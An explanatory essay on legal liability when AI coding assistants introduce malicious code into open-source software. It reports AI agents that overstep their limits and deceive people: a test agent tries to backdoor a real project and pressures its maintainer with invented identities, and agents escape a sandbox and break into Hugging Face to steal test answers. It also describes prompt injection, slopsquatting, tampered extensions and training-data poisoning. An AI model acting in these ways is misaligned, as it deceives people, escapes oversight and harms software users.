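# Who bears liability when AI coding assistants introduce malicious code into shared software

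## The parties, the shared code and the basic legal terms

An AI coding assistant is software, built on a language model, that suggests or writes computer code. Programmers use these assistants at work and in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, copy and reuse under a free licence. If an assistant puts malicious code (code whose function is to harm or deceive the people who run it) into such a project, the damage can reach thousands of businesses and consumers who never used the assistant or heard of the project. Liability is the legal duty to pay for that damage. The parties that might be liable are the company that sells the assistant, the company that trained its model, the developer who accepted the code, the maintainer who let it into the project, the site that distributed it, and the business that built it into a product. Which of them is liable depends on general rules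 about contracts, carelessness and defective products, many of which are older than the software industry.

### How shared code reaches its users

Most open-source projects are stored on a code host, a site that keeps and distributes code, of which GitHub is the best known. An outsider who wants to change a project edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edited copy into the original. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual process, in which collaborators read and comment on the changed lines, automated tests run against the change, and someone merges it. The maintainer is the person who decides whether to merge. The change affects almost nobody except its author until it is merged, when it becomes part of the project and goes to everyone who installs the next release.

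Projects usually publish their releases as packages, bundles of code that a programmer can install by name from a public registry. A package that other software needs in order to run is called a dependency. One install command from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, fetches the named package and every package it depends on, directly or indirectly. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025), an article on tort law and open-source code, cites an industry estimate that a typical project draws in hundreds or even thousands of others. Updates are distributed the same way, and Choi notes that they often enter running systems automatically.

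The downstream company is the last party in the chain. It builds shared code into its own product or systems, and its computers do most of the downloading. Sonatype (2026), a security firm that also runs Maven Central, the main registry for Java, counted 9.8 trillion downloads from the four largest registries in 2025, 67% more than the year before. Cloud providers accounted for 86% of Maven Central's traffic. That pattern suggests that servers are repeatedly rebuilding the same programs, so the download total is a poor measure of how many people chose a package, but it does show that a person is seldom present when one is downloaded.

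Nearly all commercial software now contains open-source code. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) found it in 98% of the 947 commercial codebases that the firm audited between November 2024 and October 2025. The average application had 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 a year earlier. The sample consisted of the firm's own audit clients, many of them in the middle of a merger or sale, and was not random, but the bias would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. It may matter more for liability that automated scans of package lists found only 84% of the components, so a company that relies on its package list does not know everything it ships. Closer analysis found the rest, which someone had copied in by hand, received from a supplier or pasted from an AI assistant.

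By one count that Choi cites, about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have only one maintainer. Many of these projects are surely trivial, but XZ Utils, a data compression tool, is part of almost every Linux and Unix installation, which means hundreds of millions of computers. For years, one man maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

### What a coding assistant does

The first widely used assistants only suggested code. *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025) compares the original GitHub Copilot to autocomplete. As the programmer types, the tool proposes the next lines, and the programmer keeps or discards them. Someone has therefore at least seen the code before it enters the project.

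Given a task described in ordinary language, an agent can plan the program, write the code, find suitable open-source components, test the result and correct its own errors. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, note that the agent may run commands, read and modify files, install dependencies and call outside services. It often does so with the developer's own access rights, which tend to be broad. An agent can therefore install a package, and the package's code can run, before the developer has looked at the package or its code. The developer may still read the finished change before submitting it, but some accept the agent's output without reviewing it, a practice Kemper calls "vibe coding".

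Agents also produce more changes for somebody to check. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a May 2026 study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, measured how three generations of tools affected commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. The number of projects grew by only 50%, so much of the extra code went into existing projects, giving their maintainers more to check.

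The tool vendor sells or supplies an AI coding assistant, and the model provider trains the language model that writes the code. These may be two different companies. Anthropic fills both roles for Claude Code, but paying subscribers to GitHub's Copilot can also use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, as heise online reported in *GitHub*. A developer who picks one of those agents has paid GitHub for a product whose decisions come largely from another firm's model. If the resulting code goes into a project on GitHub, GitHub is also the code host, and a claimant could sue it as vendor or as host, on quite different grounds.

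### How much code AI writes

JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they attributed 47% to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI help and 27% to themselves unaided. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose ranges, and self-reports are unreliable, but the estimates are of the same order as what large employers report. At Google, the share of new code that AI generates rose from 25% in 2024 to 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a trained classifier instead of a survey and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that US developers put on GitHub by December 2024.

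The visible share of AI-assisted work is smaller in shared code and is rising fast. *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (AI World, 2026) examined a million repositories (project folders with their full history) that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, lists as critical. Pull requests naming an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% of the total in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found an agent's mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests on GitHub at the end of November. It also gives 30.1% for October across 32 programming languages, and some of its counts for individual agents look wrong, so neither of its percentages deserves much weight.

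All these counts are minimums. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents and found that many leave none, because they work under the developer's own name. Claude Code often leaves a signature in its commit messages. A search for the agent's own account, the method most adoption studies use, found 28,154 of its commits, and adding a search for those signatures raised the total to 850,157. Someone harmed by a line of code may be unable to tell from the project's history whether a person or an assistant wrote it.

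A merge also does not prove that a second person reviewed the code. Amplifying sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026, all in projects with some following or an organisation behind them, and found a human reviewer other than the author in 44% of them. The sample is small, and an author may have read the code carefully before submitting it.

### The running example

The following case is invented. Its facts stay the same throughout, so that each legal concept can meet the same test.

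A developer asks an AI coding assistant to make a change to a shared open-source library. The assistant includes a package that carries malicious code. The developer submits the change, and the library's maintainer, a volunteer, merges it. A code host distributes the new version. Forty companies install it and lose $9 million in downtime and repair, an average of $225,000 each. Two thousand consumers whose computers run software containing the library lose personal files, which cost $1 million to restore, an average of $500 per consumer. Nobody suffers bodily injury, and nobody finds the person who planted the package.

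The forty companies are victims, but any of them that shipped the library to consumers in its own product could also be sued.

### The legal terms

Contract law enforces promises that people or companies have made to each other, and generally only the parties to a contract can sue on it. Tort law imposes duties even where there is no agreement, such as a driver's duty to take care not to injure pedestrians. In the example, the developer has a contract with the tool vendor through the terms of service. The consumers have no contract with the vendor or the maintainer, so they would have to rely on tort to sue either of them.

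Since the mid-1990s, Choi writes, American courts have left software harms mainly to contract law, especially where the claimant has lost money without suffering physical injury. Software licences typically exclude or limit the supplier's liability, so claimants get little or no compensation. Regulation, by contrast, consists of duties that the state itself imposes and enforces. Kemper's example is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of software products to assess security risks and supply updates, and has no general counterpart in the United States. A breach of a regulatory duty may also help a victim who sues for damages.

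Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. It is the ordinary tort for accidents, and a claimant must prove four things:

1. Duty: the defendant owed the claimant, or people in the claimant's position, a duty to take care.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken in the circumstances.
3. Causation: the breach brought about the harm, and the link between them is not too remote.
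4. Loss: the claimant suffered damage of a kind for which the law gives compensation.

The claim fails if any of these four elements is missing, so a plainly careless company owes nothing if the harm would have happened anyway.

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Classic cases are using explosives and keeping dangerous animals. The claimant does not have to prove a breach of the duty of care but must still prove causation and loss, and usually a further fact that brings the case under the strict rule.

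Product liability rules make manufacturers, and sometimes importers and sellers, pay for harm caused by a defect in a product. In the EU this liability is strict, and the 2024 directive expressly treats software as a product. American states combine strict liability with tests for design and warnings that come close to requiring proof that the manufacturer was careless.

Under joint and several liability, when several parties are liable for the same harm, the victim may collect the whole loss from any one of them. Suppose a court held both the tool vendor and a downstream company liable to a consumer who had lost $500. The consumer could collect the full $500 from the vendor, even if the court thought the company was more to blame. Under the opposite rule, several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so if the company were bankrupt, the consumer would not recover the company's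 share. Many American states have partly or fully adopted several liability.

Recourse lets a party that has paid the victim recover a share from others who were liable. American lawyers usually call it contribution. If the vendor and the company in the last example were equally responsible and the vendor had paid the $500, it could claim $250 from the company. Recourse is worth only as much as the other party can pay. The person who planted the package deserves to bear the whole $10 million but cannot be found, so recourse against that person is worth nothing. Either the money comes from parties who were at worst careless, or the victims bear the loss.

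## How an AI coding assistant can introduce malicious code

The running example does not explain why the assistant included the malicious package. The model may have made up a package name that a criminal had already registered. A stranger may have fed the assistant instructions, tampered with the tool, or tampered with the data used to train its model. An agent may even write malware nobody asked for. The explanation matters for liability because each of these five routes depends on a different decision, and different people had a chance to stop the attack.

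### Malicious code and vulnerabilities

Code is malicious because of what it does, such as copying passwords to a stranger's server. A vulnerability is a flaw, usually accidental, that an attacker can exploit. If a programmer forgets to make a web page check who is requesting a customer's records before showing them, the page is vulnerable, but nobody is harmed until someone exploits the flaw.

A deliberately planted flaw that looks like an accident is harder to classify. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes training examples in which an attacker has replaced a safe function for building web pages with an unsafe one that does much the same job. Programmers can make that substitution by mistake, so the same line could appear in one project through carelessness and in another because an attacker wanted a way in.

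Code that steals passwords is recognizably malicious because it has no innocent use. A flaw planted to let an attacker in is also malicious, but recognizing it as such requires knowing who put it there and why. Whoever finds the flaw usually doesn't know this. A claimant might prove that a line of code was unsafe but never learn whether it was an accident, so some malicious code will be mistaken for merely vulnerable code.

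A coding assistant can write malicious code even when neither the developer nor the tool vendor meant any harm, because its model may have learned an unsafe function from data that an attacker planted. If the model learned the same function from ordinary sloppy code on the web, the developer would see the same suggestion, but it would be a vulnerability rather than malicious code.

### Packages that do not exist

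A language model writes package names by producing likely text, and sometimes the package it names does not exist. Researchers call this a package hallucination. An attacker can ask a model common programming questions, collect the made-up names, and register malicious packages under them. A developer who later follows the same suggestion will install the attacker's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack "slopsquatting".

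The attack is cheap. Registration is free, and neither npm nor PyPI, the main registry for Python, reviews a newcomer's first upload.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different made-up names.

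Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the earlier study's questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the 199,840 answers against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist, depending on the model, and 2.2% to 3.4% of all answers contained at least one such name. The best model in the earlier study had a rate of 3.59%, so the rate for leading commercial models had hardly changed in two years. The improvement was in models that anyone can download. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one in Churilov's sample, had a rate of 4.8%, in line with the commercial models.

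Smaller models that run on a developer's own computer vary much more. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a set of these models on 300 prompts and found rates of 0 to 10% on routine coding. The rates rose to 40 to 73% on prompts they wrote to provoke the error. Few developers write such prompts by accident, so the lower range is the better guide to everyday use.

Churilov tested models that answered from memory. An agent can instead look up a package in the registry before installing it, which should catch most made-up names. But once an attacker registers a made-up name, the package passes this check and the installation succeeds. Raj and Sahu therefore add a statistical classifier to their detector as a second check, which judges an existing package by its name and registry record.

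Of the 2,282 made-up names in Churilov's sample, 25 had been registered about six months later. At least one of the new packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who registered the name to prevent an attacker from using it. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

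The five models had 104 made-up package names in common, so registering one name could catch customers of several tool vendors. Churilov published the list of shared names by mistake, and in the six months it stayed public, somebody registered only one of them, for an empty package. That is mildly reassuring, although the groups were so small that the comparison could have missed a fivefold increase. For now, slopsquatting looks like a real weakness that attackers seldom exploit.

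The decisive step here is choosing the package. A developer who uses autocomplete still has to install the package and may notice that it is unknown. An agent can choose and install it alone. Tencent (2026), which offers a security plugin for this problem, observes that responsibility was fairly clear when people made and carried out such decisions themselves.

The tool vendor is well placed to notice a suspicious package, because it can have the assistant check how old a package is and who else uses it before installing anything. The registry can also block some names. Churilov reported more than 100 Python names, but PyPI's list of forbidden names and its naming rules left only 41 of them open to registration. The maintainer in the running example sees the package later, as one more name in a list of dependencies.

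### Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

A language model receives its user's request and the material it has to read as one stream of text. It cannot reliably tell them apart, so it may treat a sentence in a file, a web page or a bug report as an instruction from its user. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection.

In February 2026, prompt injection led to an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding assistant. Cline's team had set up another assistant, Anthropic's Claude Code, to sort the bug reports and requests that the public posts on the project's GitHub page. According to Willison (2026), Claude Code ran whenever any user posted a report, had permission to run commands, and received the report's title as part of its prompt. A stranger could therefore give it instructions by putting them in the title.

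The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered this flaw and, according to AI Productivity, warned Cline privately on 1 January. Khan published the finding on 9 February, and Cline fixed the flaw within half an hour. If the January date is right, the flaw remained open for more than five weeks after Khan's warning.

Eight days after the disclosure, an unknown person published an unauthorized version of Cline on npm, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The intruder used one of Cline's own publishing credentials, which still worked. The release installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the system, on each computer without asking the owner. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that Cline withdrew the release after roughly eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*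 (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan blames a prompt injection flaw and badly configured permissions. He also maintains that "No malicious code was delivered", since OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project and the rest of the package was unchanged. skybrian (2026) quotes this passage in *Postmortem*, a link-blog entry, and doubts that installing OpenClaw was harmless. That doubt seems right, because the intruder added an instruction to install powerful software on other people's computers without their knowledge, which is deceptive whatever the software's merits. The intruder could as easily have chosen destructive software.

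Claude Code followed the stranger's instructions, but Cline made the decisive choice when it let an agent that could run commands read text from anyone with a GitHub account. Cline could see both settings and had received a warning. The developers who installed the update had no reason to suspect anything, because it came from the usual source under the usual name. Liability is also complicated because Cline was the vendor of one assistant and a customer of another, and the people harmed were its own users.

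Individual developers face the same risk on their own computers. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that a malicious file could cause two of its coding tools to run certain commands without asking for confirmation. The user had to have a chat open and direct the tool to the file, so this flaw could be exploited in fewer situations than Cline's. AWS had decided which commands needed a person's approval, and a developer who relied on being asked would have had no chance to refuse.

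### Tampering with the assistant or its plugins

An attacker can also change the tool before it reaches the developer. Intruders did this to SolarWinds' network software in 2020. Coding assistants are a similar target, with unusually broad access to other people's projects.

In July 2025 someone inserted malicious code into the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds Amazon's assistant to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) is consistent with that account. It reports that the intruder used an access token with overly broad permissions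 to add code to the extension's public repository, and that the next release automatically included that code.

That release went out on 17 July. By then the extension had been installed more than 964,000 times, but this cumulative total does not show how many people received the altered version. mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025) reports that Amazon was unaware of the problem until outside researchers raised the alarm on 23 July. Amazon released a clean version the next day. AWS concluded that the malicious code had reached users but could not run because it contained a syntax error.

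The intruder had added mainly a prompt. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), it told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Ordinary language isn't usually called code, but this prompt counts as malicious code because an agent can turn it into commands and its function was to destroy data.

Amazon was the only party with a realistic chance to prevent this, since it set the token's permissions and published the release. The same reasoning applies less clearly to plugins, which outsiders write and a marketplace distributes. In June 2026 JetBrains (2026), which makes code editors and runs a plugin marketplace for them, issued a notice covering at least 14 malicious plugins that posed as AI assistants. The security firm Aikido told Enterprise Security Tech that the plugins worked exactly as promised while sending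 users' keys for paid AI services to the attacker. Some had been active since late October 2025. Users had no sign of a problem, so detection depended on the marketplace or on outside researchers, who in this case found the plugins.

The standard protection against a plugin that becomes malicious is pinning. A reviewer reads one exact version and records its digital fingerprint, and the assistant is supposed to install only that version. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* revealed that four leading agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the pin would still appear intact. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the repair as a single line that compares the code received with the pin.

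AIR sells a competing plugin marketplace, so it has an interest in alarming people. It described a weakness, not an actual attack. Exploiting the weakness requires control of a plugin's repository, but that control is not hard to get if AIR's earlier count of 925 hijacked add-ons, in use by 134,000 agents, is right.

AIR had told the four vendors about the flaw in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code that month, and OpenAI had fixed Codex by 12 August. Google declined to fix Gemini CLI, which it was retiring. In late September, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no sign of a Copilot fix and no public advisory from any of the four vendors. Anthropic's release notes did not mention the fix either, so customers who rely on them to decide when to update would have seen no urgent reason to do so.

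A developer who reviewed a plugin and pinned it had followed the usual security advice and was still exposed. According to AIR, marketplaces could block only part of the problem because the missing check was inside the agent. That leaves responsibility with the tool vendor, which omitted the check and was the only party able to add it.

### Poisoned training data

Providers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents there or in another training source so that a future model learns behaviour the attacker wants. The aim is usually a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

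Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Large models would then be fairly safe, since even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

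Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They then gave the trained models ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measured how unpredictable the continuations were.

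Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training text worked at every model size, while adding 100 had no reliable effect. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Producing gibberish is much simpler than writing malicious software. In its summary of the work, Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with a backdoor, which earlier research had found harder to instil. Later training on clean data can also weaken the effect, as Souly and colleagues found in a separate experiment in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German. But they also found that success in fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that adapts an already trained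 model to a task, depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

Other researchers have come closer to the planted flaw by studying fine-tuning. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes a way to train a code model to write vulnerable code when it meets a covert trigger and secure code otherwise. The attacker must be able to alter the fine-tuning data, which is much harder than putting a page on the web. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) targets the library of examples that some assistants consult while they work, and requires no change to training. Its test mixed 85 flawed snippets into a collection of 12,053 sound ones. Whoever chooses and maintains that library, often the tool vendor or the developer's employer, would then be responsible for what gets into it.

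All this evidence comes from experiments, and it is weakest on whether a stranger could use the open web to make a leading assistant write harmful code, which is the question that matters most here. If that happened, the decisive choice, apart from the attacker's, would be the model provider's decision to train on unvetted documents. The provider also has the best chance of noticing the problem, since it holds the data and can test the model before release. But a backdoored model behaves normally until it meets the trigger, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. The scanning method in *Detecting Data Poisoning* is meant to work by examining what a model writes, so it could in principle let a tool vendor check a model it buys from someone else.

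The developer might still catch the unsafe line in review and correct it, without ever finding out that it was more than a mistake.

### Malware that nobody asked for

The remaining route involves no outside attacker. In late July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated company network. One of the agents tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test.

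AISI's *Incident Report* describes unusual test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents open access to the internet. It had also switched off the filters that model providers use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full ability. The public does not get the models in this form. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs.

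Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. This is poor evidence that one model is more dangerous than the other. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, but most of the 17 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) rightly describes the 17-to-two comparison as a count, not a rate.

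That agent spent 34 hours on the open-source project. It planned to compromise the project's software to gain control of a machine inside the exercise, but this could not have worked because the two were not connected. It submitted a pull request containing malicious code and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, much as human attackers had done with XZ Utils. A member of the public examined the code in a secure environment and warned that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. The Hacker News reports that the change, if merged, would have compromised the computers of people working on the project and of anyone who later downloaded its installers. AISI found no harm resulting from any of the 19 actions.

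AISI had asked the agent to break into something, which is far from the routine request in the running example, but nobody had asked it to attack a real project. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it seem that the task had no legitimate solution, and the instructions did not rule out deceiving people. The episode is therefore a weak guide to everyday coding. But these conditions do not fully explain what happened, since some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to succeed legitimately. AISI does not know how far the agent treated the situation as real or as a fictional test.

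The agent picked the target and wrote the malware, but people at AISI had earlier chosen the open connection and disabled the filters, and they had no system monitoring the runs live. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI then stopped everything within an hour, which suggests that live monitoring could have ended the attempt much sooner.

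In this case, only a watchful bystander and a maintainer who refused the change protected the project. Many projects have neither. In Amplifying's sample of merged pull requests from agents, fewer than half had a human reviewer other than the author.

### The decisive choice on each route

The table leaves out the attacker's own choices, since the attacker is usually beyond the reach of a claim.

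| Route | Decisive choice | Party best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Package that does not exist | The assistant names the package, and the developer or the agent installs it | Tool vendor, which can build in a check of the package's age and history |
| Prompt injection | Whoever sets up the agent lets it read strangers' text and run commands (Cline, in the 2026 case) | The same party, which can see both permissions |
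| Tampered release or plugin | The tool vendor issues an over-powerful credential (Amazon Q) or omits a check (Plugin4Shell) | Tool vendor; for plugins that are malicious from the start, the marketplace |
| Poisoned training data | The model provider trains on documents that nobody has vetted | Model provider, though ordinary tests may miss a backdoor |
| Malware that nobody asked for | The agent attacks a real project, after its operator has given it open internet access without live monitoring | The agent's operator, and after that the maintainer |

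## Intent and attribution when no human meant to write malware

A criminal who plants a malicious package has clearly broken the law, but it is much harder to say who has when an AI agent writes or chooses the malicious code and no person intended it. This is because computer-crime statutes usually require that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, a mental element lawyers call mens rea ("guilty mind"). The requirement affects compensation as well as punishment, since victims can sue under the main American hacking statute only if somebody violated it.

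### What the American hacking statute requires

Paragraph (a)(5) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the federal code, contains three offences. Subparagraph (A) covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" (U.S. Code, 2008) and by doing so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. A prosecutor must therefore prove that the defendant knew about the transmission and meant to cause damage. Subparagraph (B) requires only recklessness about the damage, and (C) requires no particular state of mind about it, but both apply only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system.

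Section 1030(g) lets victims of a violation sue the violator, though usually only if losses reach $5,000 within a year. Each of the forty companies in the running example would probably meet that threshold, but a consumer who lost $500 would not meet it alone.

The last sentence of 1030(g) rules out suits under the act for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. Congress added it in 2001, two years after Toshiba settled for about $2 billion with laptop buyers who had used the act to sue over faulty floppy-disk controllers. The exclusion applies only to claims under this act, so a victim can still bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law.

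The statute readily covers the outside attacker in the running example. Someone who publishes a package built to destroy files commits the offence in (A), even if an assistant installed it. Federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if that person had performed it, which should also cover an attacker who uses prompt injection to make someone else's agent carry out the act. If the package only copied passwords, it is doubtful that this would count as "damage", and a prosecutor would more naturally charge the separate offence of obtaining information through unauthorized access.

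Now suppose the developer noticed that the package was two days old and had no other users, suspected something was wrong, and submitted the change anyway to meet a deadline. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. That might establish that the developer knowingly transmitted malicious code, but not that the developer intended to cause damage. Subparagraph (B) would not apply either, because the developer did not intentionally access the victims' computers. The developer may well have been careless, even reckless, but that is a matter for negligence law.

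The assistant cannot be a defendant because the CFAA's offences apply to people and organisations, not software. The running example also involves no criminal intent that a court could transfer from the assistant to its vendor, since a human employee who had innocently picked the same package would have committed no crime. The forty companies' CFAA claim against the vendor would therefore fail even if the act did not bar claims for negligent design.

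The difficult cases are those in which an agent does something that would clearly be a crime if a person did it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that the intruders were its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

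Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, summarise OpenAI's account. The company was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, escaped the sandbox, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. No one has reported that a human told them to do this.

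A later lawsuit gives a longer timeline, based on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and an independent investigation published the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. On 26 June they took administrator control of that server. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face and uploaded a malicious dataset that made its servers reveal more. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small compartment to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. About 700 agents took part.

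In their written reasoning, some of the agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and another called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If a human employee had written these notes, they would be damning evidence of intent. But no one at OpenAI appears to have read them in time. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

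What OpenAI's staff understood in early July may therefore matter more than what the agents wrote. If they took the server offline because they knew agents had escaped through it, restarting two days later looks reckless. They may instead have repaired one compromised machine without realizing how far the agents had gone. Neither version amounts to intentionally accessing Hugging Face's computers, so the staff's conduct is difficult to fit into any of the three offences in paragraph (a)(5). Johnson (2026) similarly warns in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may offer no clear answer.

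### Whose act was it?

The simplest approach is to treat an AI system as a tool and attribute its actions to its user. This assumes that software has no will of its own and that somebody chose to run it. American agency law tends toward this view: the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The approach works when a criminal directs an agent at a victim, but it is much less helpful when the agent chooses both the target and the method. OpenAI's testers wanted attacks inside the sandbox, and treating them as users of a tool identifies who ran it but doesn't show that they intended what followed. With coding assistants, it is also unclear who the user is, because the developer types the request but the vendor may have decided which commands the agent can run without asking.

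Another approach is vicarious liability, which makes one person liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. Most often, it makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and sometimes even if the employer had forbidden the act. On this view, an operator who gives an AI agent a task, controls its working conditions and benefits from the result should be liable for the agent's wrongs in the same way. The Hugging Face agents probably acted in the course of their work in this sense, since they were cheating on the test that OpenAI had set them.

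Vicarious liability normally makes one party liable for a wrong that another has committed. An employee can be negligent or form an intent, and the employer is then liable. An AI agent is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty, so strictly speaking it commits no wrong for which someone else could be vicariously liable.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that present AI systems lack intentions in the human sense. They argue that the law should judge these systems' behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care, rather than by intent, and hold the people and companies that design and deploy them to those standards. Otherwise, a company could reduce its legal duties by replacing a person with a program. This seems right for negligence, and it requires little new law, because negligence has never depended on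 what the defendant privately intended.

Their approach is harder to apply to crimes of intent. One objective standard they mention presumes that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their acts. The US Supreme Court held in 1979 that a judge in a criminal trial may not instruct a jury to presume intent in that way. A jury may infer intent from the evidence, but foreseeing that an agent might break out is not the same as intending it to.

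A court could also treat the system's conduct as the company's own rather than as that of an agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia came close to this. The airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

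*Moffatt* supports only a modest version of the claim that companies must answer for their AI, though lawyers often cite it as proof. The decision binds no other court. It concerned negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal did not have to find intent. The customer also dealt directly with the airline, whereas the consumers in the running example never dealt with the tool vendor.

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes a more ambitious proposal by Mihailis Diamantis. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law would treat the system's conduct as the company's, including for criminal purposes. Courts would infer the guilty mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that a pattern may be difficult to prove and that the company's guilt would not depend on how good its safeguards were. The control requirement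 is also a problem, because the worst incidents are those in which the company lost control, and a defendant would argue that the requirement was therefore not met. A court could answer that the company controlled the circumstances that led to the loss of control, but it would then in effect be judging the company's precautions.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, did not sue. It formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. It may have recovered its losses privately. Either way, no court decided whether a victim could make OpenAI pay.

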